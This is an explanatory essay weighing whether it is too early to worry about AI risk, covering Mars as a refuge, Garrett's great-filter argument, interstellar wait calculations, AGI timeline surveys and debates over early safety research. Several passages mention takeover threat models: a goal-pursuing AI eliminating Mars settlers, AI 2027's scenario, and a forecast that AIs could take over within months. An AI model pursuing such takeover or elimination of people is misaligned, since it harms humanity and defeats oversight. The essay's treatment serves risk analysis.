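An AI threat on Earth could also reach settlers on Mars. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to get there, so software could arrive far faster than any passenger. The settlers would depend on computers for their air and water, and those computers would need regular updates from Earth. Robots sent after them would need neither air nor water. Even without an attack, the settlement would die if the supply ships stopped before it could make everything it used, including computer chips.

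A second planet is good protection against a disaster that stays on the first, such as an asteroid impact or a pandemic. Some AI disasters might also stay on Earth. For example, an AI system in charge of weapons could start a nuclear war by mistake and destroy itself along with everyone on Earth, but the fallout wouldn't reach Mars. Mars gives much less protection against a system that pursues a goal and predicts that the settlers will get in its way.

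Escape might work at a great enough distance. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that because the universe is expanding, a group that left for its far reaches at a high enough fraction of light speed could get to places where no later pursuer could catch up. The group would be safe there from almost anything, but the trip needs technology more advanced than anything in Starshot's plans, and on Armstrong and Sandberg's own assumptions that technology comes after AI.

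In any case, the refuge is not close to being built. SpaceX postponed a Mars mission planned for 2026 to go to the Moon first, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in AIAA's *SpaceX Puts Mars Plans on Hold to Prioritize NASA Moon Effort* (2026). Even after a successful landing, a settlement that could survive without Earth would be a very long way off.

### Garrett and the silent sky

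Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, starts from this gap between AI and space settlement in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He suggests that AI explains why astronomers have found no trace of alien civilisations. The "great filter" in the title is researchers' term for a barrier that stops almost all life from becoming a lasting, visible civilisation.

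He reasons that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, because developing it mostly takes computing, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries, because it must overcome limits of energy, materials and biology. He expects the same to be true of any technical species, so each would develop superintelligence while it still lives on a single planet, where one catastrophe could wipe it out. If a species lived on several planets, some could survive and learn from what went wrong on the others, or it could test advanced AI on one without risking the rest.

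Garrett infers that a civilisation typically sends out detectable radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. He puts this lifetime, *L*, into the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we might detect now. The astronomical factors (how often stars form, how many have planets, and how many of those planets suit life) multiply to about 0.1 per year. An optimistic guess for the biological and social factors (how often life starts, becomes intelligent and develops technology) is another 0.1. That gives about 0.01 × *L*, or one to two civilisations. With so few in the whole galaxy, it's no surprise that radio searches have found nothing.

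Garrett takes the lifetime from his theory rather than from observations. He assumes that AI ends civilisations early and then shows that the search results are consistent with this, but they are also consistent with many other explanations. He mentions that biologists put the chances of life and intelligence many orders of magnitude below 0.1. If the true figure were one in a million, the galaxy would have on average only 0.1 civilisations at any time, even if each lasted a million years, and we wouldn't need AI to explain why the searches have found none.

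A more serious objection is that a superintelligence that destroyed its makers would still exist. Garrett writes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. Long journeys would not be a problem for it. The death of the biological species therefore doesn't explain the silence, and his conclusion has both the biological civilisation and its machine successor coming to an end. A nuclear war started by AI systems that still depended on people might end both. It is much harder to see why a superintelligence able to survive without people would reliably die out too.

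*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a filter can't account for the silence if it strikes only after a species has developed self-copying probes, because the probes would carry on without the species. Armstrong and Sandberg likewise argue that extinction would have to strike reliably before the first launch, and that the gap between gaining dangerous technology and launching probes could be as short as a few decades. Some species might settle their own solar system before taking up the riskier technologies, and only a few would have to get past the filter for someone to notice them.

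Garrett could answer that the machines may be out there but hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a civilisation with advanced AI and self-running industry would probably send out at least some quiet probes or archives, since this would help to preserve life and knowledge. We might easily miss those. But if advanced civilisations are usually quiet, we'd hear nothing whether or not their AI had killed them, so we couldn't learn anything about AI from the silence.

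Garrett's comparison of the two technologies doesn't depend on any of this astronomy. If AI is likely to become dangerous well before people can live independently of Earth, humanity will have no refuge when it does. In that case, the fact that space settlement is far off is a reason to worry more about AI.

### Leaving too early

Interstellar travel can support the too-early argument better than the Mars comparison does. Suppose a journey to some star takes 400 years with today's ships, and ships double in speed every century. A crew that leaves now arrives in year 400. A crew that leaves in year 100 needs only 200 years, so it arrives in year 300, a century before the first crew.

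Waiting doesn't pay for ever, though. A crew that leaves in year 200 also arrives in year 300, and one that leaves in year 300 doesn't get there until year 350. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, showed that there is a best time to go, and called the working-out of it the wait calculation. If the journey takes *T* years today and speed doubles every *h* years, a crew that waits *t* years arrives after

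*t* + *T* / 2^(*t*/*h*)

years in total. As long as another year of waiting shortens the journey by more than a year, the crew should wait. The two balance when the journey has come down to *h*/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time, and after that the crew should go. In the example, this means leaving in about year 147, travelling for 144 years and arriving in year 291.

Kennedy's own example is a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. The trip would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second, the speed Centauri Dreams starts with in its account of his paper. Kennedy found that the best plan was to wait about 635 years and then make the trip in 145, according to a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). Fermi Explorer's journey would take almost 80,000 years, so by this standard it would be leaving far too early, although a probe that costs under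 $15 million may be worth sending for other reasons.

Waiting isn't always worthwhile under this calculation. With Heller's doubling time of 15 years, it is pointless for any journey that already takes less than about 22 years, and a Starshot probe would take about 20. Kennedy also says it is irrational to keep putting off a voyage just because something faster may come along, and his result gives a date for departure.

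In the AI version of this argument, safety research begun now is the slow ship, because researchers who start later will have better tools and more advanced systems to study. They may get further in a year than today's researchers get in ten. Edwin Turner, an astrophysicist involved in Starshot from early on, made a similar point about technology in general. He told Scientific American that it is hard to think of any major technology today that people could have usefully contributed to 200 years ago. This is a much more serious version of premise 3 than the joke about Mars, and over two centuries it is probably right.

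But researchers who start today can adopt better tools as they appear, whereas interstellar voyagers, as Kennedy (2013) notes, keep the technology they had when they left. If researchers start early, later work may supersede some of their effort, while the crew in the example is stuck with a slow ship for 400 years.

Kennedy's formula also assumes that ships will keep improving while the crew waits, but someone has to improve them. A commenter on Centauri Dreams recalled a computation that took a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982 and that his $400 home computer could later do in under two hours. He could have waited for the faster computer, but he would have missed what he learned from writing the program. He added that if everyone waited, nobody would build the faster computers.

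The comparison fits worst when someone else sets the deadline. The trip to Barnard's Star has no deadline, but suppose the crew in the first example is carrying medicine that people at the destination must have by year 450. If the crew leaves now, it arrives in year 400 even if ships never improve. If it waits a century, it arrives in year 300 if speeds double as expected, but in year 500 if they don't improve. Waiting could therefore make the crew a century earlier or a century later, which is a reasonable gamble when there is no deadline. It is a bad one here, because arriving early gains the crew little and arriving late makes the voyage useless.

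A tighter deadline can make waiting the better choice. If the medicine has to arrive by year 350, a crew that leaves now is certain to be late, and only a faster ship that leaves later could make it in time. When there is a deadline, the person deciding therefore has to consider how likely each plan is to meet it, which Kennedy's formula leaves out.

With AI, competing companies largely set the deadline for safety research, and no safety researcher knows when it is. The researchers' tools also improve partly because AI improves. Waiting for more capable systems to study and use may well speed up the research, but the systems it was meant to make safe will also be closer by then.

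## How far off human-level AI is, according to forecasts

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle premise 2 by asking experts. The scientific society AAAI sent his single question to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of important work. The question included Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 fellows who answered expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen.

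Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts see AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell objected that he hadn't asked anyone about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, although he thinks superintelligence is dangerous. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, we should also ignore climate change.

Bostrom had used an earlier survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, which did ask about harm. More than half of respondents thought it would take over 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%. More than half also saw at least a 15% chance that its effect on humanity would be bad or catastrophic, so at least some respondents must have held both views.

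Etzioni also allowed only one answer per person. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 60% chance that it would come later would rightly have chosen "more than 25 years". So would a fellow who was sure it was 300 years away. We can't tell how many of the 54 people who chose that answer held each view.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 experts, most of them academics. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone rated both statements, at least 19% agreed with both. Some of these people may have been thinking of catastrophes that AI could cause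 well before AGI arrives. Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, so the percentages are rough.

### The latest forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest round, for which the group collected answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The group invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues and received 1,580 usable responses. It thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

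The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the round of April and May 2026. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts submitted by the public.

Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and the writer Scott Alexander have each published their own probabilities, Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* and Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*. That scenario, published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave the group's view on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

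| Who | When | What has to exist | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Other respondents in the same survey | December 2024 | Machines that can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
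| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same, with the same condition | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | 2032 |
| Ord, in Forethought | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would sooner lose all its human ones | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

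The eight forecasts in the table are about different events. An AI that can do AI research better than people might still be unable to fix a boiler, so the last row's date of 2027 and the first row's date of 2042 could both be right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates also depend on a condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the 2050 median applies only to that 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 comes to roughly 40%, and the date by which it is as likely as not has to be later. (Multiplying medians like this is only approximate.)

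The panelists were predicting whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is different from predicting whether it will exist. For an earlier report, the institute had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world looked most like a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the average expert's answer was 23%. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after criticism. An expert could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it has.

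Lifland and colleagues moved their dates because of a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI is already speeding up AI research this much, better AI should speed it up further. Lifland and colleagues now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

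Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same report less dramatically. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility, but he also thinks that giving it no meaningful chance is clearly a mistake. He reports in the same post that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

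### Every task or every occupation

The first two rows of the table differ by 56 years, although they come from the same survey. This is odd because occupations are made of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that AI Impacts gives the two questions to different people, so this gap can arise without any respondent contradicting themselves. But both groups come from the same pool of researchers, and the gap has recurred across rounds of the survey. The medians were 2059 for tasks and 2164 for occupations in 2022, and 2047 and 2116 in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the 2023 gap as evidence that the wording of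 a question can have a very large effect on the answer.

According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The word "occupation" may make people think of nurses, judges and plumbers, while "task" makes them think of things researchers already test machines on. Respondents may also start to estimate when people would let a machine do a job instead of when a machine could do it, and getting permission can take much longer.

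The occupations question gives premise 2 some support, since its median answer, 2098, is a long way off and comes from the same experts. But the researchers who answered that question in 2023 also gave a 10% chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2037, so even the wording that produces the latest dates leaves a substantial chance of an early one. It would also be wrong to treat either 2098 or 2042 as what experts believe and ignore the other. Changing the wording moves the median by half a century, so the respondents probably don't have a settled view.

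Vague definitions also make forecasting harder. Forethought gives Ord's comparison of AGI to a cloud on a mountain. From the valley, hikers can sensibly talk about being in the cloud and later above it, and they can plan for both. Once they are climbing through thickening mist, nobody can say at which step they entered the cloud. Ord thinks it is already getting misty, since a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that present systems qualify as AGI. He instead forecasts transformative AI, whose arrival would be easier to agree on. By this he means AI that doubles the rate of progress and could also take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

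### Reading a spread of dates

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after 2026. He therefore gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, a 40% chance between 2029 and 2038, a 40% chance between 2038 and 2126, and a 10% chance of arriving later or never.

Ord's forecast is that transformative AI is probably over ten years away but has a one in ten chance of arriving within three. He would seem fairly relaxed to someone who heard only the first part and alarmed to someone who heard only the second. He suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines arises this way. People who worry about extinction talk about the next few years because an early arrival would matter so much, while more conservative people talk about what is most likely.

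In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided the forecast by American presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If Kokotajlo had told a minister "four years", the minister would probably have heard "between three and five years", which is far more precise than his forecast.

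The same arithmetic applies to premise 2. In 2015 Ng spoke of hundreds of years, maybe thousands. Ord gives about 10% to everything beyond a century, so on his forecast Ng's original dates are about as likely as arrival within three years. A milder version of the premise, that the danger is more than a decade off, has slightly better than even odds. Neither version is likely enough to rule out an early arrival, and someone who wants to stop worrying needs to do that, or at least show that the chance is too small to matter.

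Ord thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape. His main reason is that well-informed people disagree, so being confident in a narrow range means assuming you see more clearly than equally capable people who disagree with you. His other reason is that experts' own forecasts are already broad. In a collection of leading estimates from 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

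This argument depends on who counts as equally capable. Most people think AGI hasn't happened yet, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly, and there is no obvious way to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Ord responds by giving some weight to all of them, but someone who has found a specific mistake in the other side's reasoning has a reason to give that side less. Lifland and colleagues could also argue that METR's report is new evidence that came out after Ord arrived at his numbers. They may be right, but many forecasters have thought that the latest evidence justified a narrow range.

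### Why it may take longer

Several prominent sceptics think present methods are missing something. Yann LeCun has long argued that language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack a good model of how the physical world works and can't plan with one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that such systems are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data, and he wants to combine them with explicit, rule-based reasoning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led work on self-driving at Tesla, said in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He reasoned that the AI agents of the time could not keep learning on the job as a new employee does, and his experience with self-driving had taught him that most of the work remains when a system works 90% of the time.

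Ord is less sure that anything fundamental is missing, but he has other reasons for expecting a long wait. AI keeps going from poor to nearly perfect scores on each new test, and nobody knows how many more tests it will have to master before it reaches AGI. Part of the recent growth in AI computing came from companies spending much more money and taking over existing chips, and neither can continue indefinitely. The supply of human writing to learn from is also limited, and each year's new books and papers add little to it.

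The biggest recent gains have been in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and the system can try again millions of times. Most work doesn't allow this. An AI that learned to run a café in the same way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. Even a newly trained superintelligence might be like a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. Ord would hesitate to make it chief executive of Apple, and he guesses that it could need six months to 20 years of experience first, depending on the job.

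Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses records of AI's work inside the companies that build it. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from standard tests are more than 30 times longer. Exponential growth could close that gap in a few years, but Naam argues that performance on real work is also improving much more slowly than the forecasts assume. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration that METR attributed mostly to AI.

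Naam's evidence is most relevant to the forecasts for 2027, which depend on AI taking over this kind of work. It gives much less support to a forecast of 2100. LeCun and Marcus may be right that the field needs a new idea, but we can't infer from that when someone will have it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. In the poll, 52% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% thought that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. So some of those who think a breakthrough is necessary must expect it soon.

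Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers' views deserve attention because they see unreleased systems, but their jobs, and often their shares, depend on AI being important. Academics are under less of that pressure but may be judging from older models. Despite disagreeing about timing, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

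### Long timelines used to be longer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in a 2025 essay that the meaning of "long timelines" has changed. According to Forethought's summary of the essay, before ChatGPT came out in 2022, people with short timelines thought AGI might be 10 to 20 years away and wanted to start preparing because that could take just as long. People with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years, or possibly even this century, and thought work on controlling it was premature. Now people with short timelines talk about the next few years, and many who argue for long ones expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

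Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as an example of someone with long timelines today. Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of remote work is 2045. In 2015, when 2045 was 30 years away, the same forecast would have put him close to the camp with short timelines.

So a person can keep believing that it is too early to worry even after the forecast behind that belief has changed a lot. If work on AI control was premature in 2015 because human-level AI was at least 30 years away, that reason doesn't apply to someone who now expects it in 15 years. They might have another reason, such as thinking that early work is useless, but then they would be defending premise 3.

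The answers about superintelligence have also changed. In Etzioni's survey, 67.5% of the fellows put it more than 25 years away and a quarter said never. In the Cybernews poll ten years later, only 12.7% put it more than 25 years away, and 5.9% thought it already existed. Both groups of respondents are small, and they are not really comparable. AAAI fellows are much more senior than the average author of a paper, and Cybernews used a somewhat weaker definition. These differences could explain some of the change, but probably not most of it.

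Toner's observation doesn't show that the new dates are right. Everyone in the field saw ChatGPT at the same time, and people who react to the same event can all overreact. The largest shift in the AI Impacts surveys, from 2059 to 2047, came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

### How forecasts have turned out

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They still can't. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the plan for intergalactic probes, worked with Kaj Sotala to study 95 dated predictions of AI. They reported in 2012 that a large share put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and that experts' predictions were much like non-experts'.

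This is the best historical evidence for discounting forecasts of early AI, including some current ones. In December 2024, researchers gave AI Impacts a median date of 2042 for human-level machines. That was 18 years away, about as far off as forecasters have long tended to put them. But Simon's failure is as much a reason to distrust confidence that human-level AI is centuries away as confidence that it will arrive within twenty years.

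The forecasts of the fellows Etzioni surveyed have been reasonably accurate so far. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years. That period ended in March 2026, and very few researchers think superintelligence has arrived.

Other forecasts have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of the seven, the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

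A 30% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened, and a human shares the credit for this proof. But if the proof stands, it came in 2026, and someone who thought it would probably not happen by 2040 presumably didn't expect it so soon. Mathematics is also the field where an AI can most easily check its own work, so the result may be weak evidence of how soon AI will run a café.

The median forecast for human-level AI in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. In eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. If forecasters were using all their evidence well, their revisions should be hard to predict, some earlier and some later. Three consecutive revisions to earlier dates suggest that the researchers had been underestimating progress, although three is a small number and each survey had different respondents.

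Forecasts on Metaculus have moved both earlier and later. Ord reproduces a chart by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in which the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 in five years. The forecasters have since chosen a later date, apparently because they decided the earlier one was too soon. In July 2026 their median for the first general AI system was October 2032, more than six years away.

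The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts most often, partly because it publishes so many. In 2023, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. His median had moved later by the time the group was writing *AI 2027*, so the scenario already placed such AI earlier than his median did. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the progress they could measure was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

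The forecasts then began to move earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and said they felt somewhat more confident because their methods had improved. Less than three months later, METR's report implied a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

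The group deserves credit for making forecasts that anyone can check. Most people who say that AI is far away, or close, never give a number that could turn out to be wrong. But a forecast that moves by three years in three months could move back just as quickly. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote the November update in a hurry and that it may contain modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions. It seems reasonable to take their forecast as evidence that 2027 is a real possibility and to put less weight on the exact odds.

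Forecasts have also been too pessimistic about technical progress, most famously in physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Dafoe and Russell recount that Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Detailed designs for reactors and bombs followed within a few years, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945.

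People remember Rutherford's mistake because of its extraordinary timing, while the many physicists who correctly called something impossible are mostly forgotten. We therefore can't use his mistake to estimate how often breakthroughs arrive unexpectedly. It does show that an expert's failure to see a path is weak evidence that none exists. Rutherford knew as much about the atom as anyone alive, yet he couldn't see how to release its energy the day before Szilard worked it out.

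## Whether work done long in advance is useful

If human-level AI is thirty or forty years away, people who work on its dangers today might help those who eventually have to control it, or they might spend their careers on a machine that nobody ever builds. According to the first half of premise 3, this work is mostly a waste of time.

### Airbags before cars

Michael Littman, who teaches at Brown University, has defended this view in two interviews. He made the comparison with airbags designed before the car in the first, in 2015. In the passage that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, he also called it "futile" to study AGI safety seriously without understanding AGI, because safety depends on context and the context was still absurdly speculative.

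An engineer designing an airbag has to know which way people in cars face, how far they sit from the steering wheel, and how quickly a car stops when it hits a wall. An inventor in 1800 who wanted to protect future travellers knew none of this, and would probably have tried to prevent injuries from bolting horses.

Two years later, Jeff Kaufman spoke to Littman while trying to assess the risk from superintelligence. In *Conversation with Michael Littman*, Kaufman (2017) reports that Littman expected AGI at some point but thought it was far off, both in years and in the conceptual work remaining. Littman didn't believe that anyone could get there with the methods of the time, deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). He thought nobody could productively reduce the risk yet because many breakthroughs were still missing. He also worried that people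 in the field were making deductions that were consistent with one another but never tested against the world.

Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reports that LeCun, at a Meta event in Paris, compared talking about AI safety now to asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which didn't exist yet. Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?* quotes the remark, which TechSpot credits to the BBC. In the quotation, LeCun makes clear that he is comparing the turbojet to human-level AI, which hasn't been invented yet. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, and he expects them to do the same with AI.

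Frank Whittle, a young British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930 and didn't get an engine running until 1937. Someone who read his application could already have asked what would happen if a turbine blade broke at full speed, but could hardly have written a maintenance schedule.

LeCun gave a longer version in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, where he said it took decades of fine-tuning to make airliners safe. The editors added a note that this trial and error killed thousands of passengers. Similarly, people drove cars for most of a century before airbags became common. Both technologies became safer because each accident killed a limited number of people and left others to investigate. Someone who expects AI to follow the same path also has to expect its accidents to be small enough to learn from.

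In the same interview, LeCun said that he had thought for years about how to make superintelligent machines safe. He would hard-wire certain objectives into the system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. He admits that someone still has to design these guardrails, a task he compares to writing laws for people. This is a safety proposal for a machine that he says nobody knows how to design. It may be a good one, but he can't easily make it while holding that such proposals are pointless for now.

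Littman is more consistent, because he accepts scoping out possibilities and objects only to proposals for specific mechanisms. If he is right, some early work is still worth doing.

### Nearsightedness

Ord (2014), who thinks AI is a serious danger, makes the most careful case for delay in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He writes that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help, so early work is less well aimed.

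Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI wasn't the greatest risk, or that she had worked on the wrong part of it. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee any of this, but she could have achieved more by waiting until she knew what was needed.

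Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. (Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up.) He doesn't show a calculation, but moderate guesses can give a similar figure. Suppose early research has a 50% chance of addressing the right risk, a 50% chance of taking the right approach and a 50% chance of being something nobody else would have done. Suppose also that later tools would let a researcher do it in half the time. Multiplying the four halves gives one sixteenth, or about 6%. If the first three chances are 80% each and better tools don't help, the result is 51%. Ord's estimate therefore depends heavily on how well people can predict the future, and in 2014 that meant predicting about 25 to 35 years ahead. The expert survey he cites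 gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers who took part.

It can be hard to tell when we know enough about future AI to do useful safety work on it. According to Kahn, LeCun told reporters in 2023 that people would almost completely abandon language models within a few years. A safety researcher who believed him would have avoided working on them. More than three years later, the leading AI systems still rely on language models.

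Even if they accept Ord's estimate, researchers can't save their effort for later. A researcher who is forty now may well have retired by 2055, and she can carry this year's work forward only by turning it into something that lasts, such as money, knowledge or trained students. The practical question is which uses of her time will keep their value.

An extreme version of the case for waiting is to leave safety research to AI systems that will be better at it than we are. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives two reasons not to rely on this. First, AI's abilities are uneven, so there will probably be no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research on its own and the large-scale use of powerful AI agents. The automated researchers would then have to do the safety work while such agents were already in wide use. Second, safety will take many overlapping defences, each with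 holes, and a lot of work on infrastructure before and after release, so an AI is unlikely to provide it with a single brilliant idea. The first reason rests on a forecast that could be wrong, but the second fits LeCun's own account of how airliners became safe.

### The asteroid of 2069

Russell argues that if astronomers in 2019 had found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would have waited until 2068 to work on a solution. People would have started an emergency project at once, because they couldn't have known in advance how long the solution would take.

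His reasoning gives a simple rule:

latest safe start = arrival date − lead time

If it takes 15 years to build and launch something that can deflect the asteroid, the work has to start by 2054, but if it takes 50, it has to start in 2019.

With AI, both the arrival date and the time needed to develop protection are uncertain. Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in 20, 40 or 60 years, and the protection is equally likely to take 10 or 30 years. If the two are independent, there are six equally likely combinations. The protection is ready in time if it takes no longer than the time left when work starts.

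| Work starts | Combinations in which it finishes in time | Chance of being ready |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| In 10 years | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| In 20 years | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| In 30 years | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| In 40 years | 1 of 6 | 17% |

The average arrival is 40 years away and the average lead time is 20 years, so a planner who subtracts one average from the other will start in 20 years and have a 50% chance of finishing too late. Starting now raises the chance of success to 83%, the highest possible, because a 30-year project can't meet a 20-year deadline. Waiting ten years wouldn't lower that chance in this example, but the planner could know this only by knowing the possible dates.

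Better tools would help people who start later, as they do in the wait calculation for starships. Suppose progress elsewhere shortens the 30-year project to 10 years for anyone who starts 20 years from now. Their chance of being ready rises from 50% to 67%, still lower than 83%, because in a third of the cases the AI arrives just as they begin.

Russell's asteroid example leaves out the main reason to wait, which is that distant dangers are usually hard to foresee. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, it will be the same rock in fifty years, and everyone agrees that success means it misses Earth. Littman's airbag example has a different gap. Nobody in 1800 had a date by which travellers would need airbags, so the example leaves out the main reason to hurry, a known deadline.

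If specific research done now is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, ten years of it will shorten the later work by less than one year. That would rarely decide whether the protection is ready in time. But lead time also includes the time needed to train researchers, build institutions, and persuade companies and governments to use what the researchers find. None of this requires knowing exactly what the dangerous machine will look like.

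### What keeps its value

Ord gives four reasons why some work is worth more when people do it early.

One is course setting, which means finding out that an effort is heading the wrong way and turning it. His example is a community that trains many specialists to fight one particular risk when it should be training people with more general skills. The longer it continues, the more careers it has misdirected. The asteroid is a good physical illustration. If a spacecraft changes the asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second a year before impact, the asteroid will be about 300 kilometres from where it would have been, which is nowhere near enough. The same push fifty years ahead moves it almost 16,000 kilometres, more than the width of the Earth. (This ignores the details of the orbit.)

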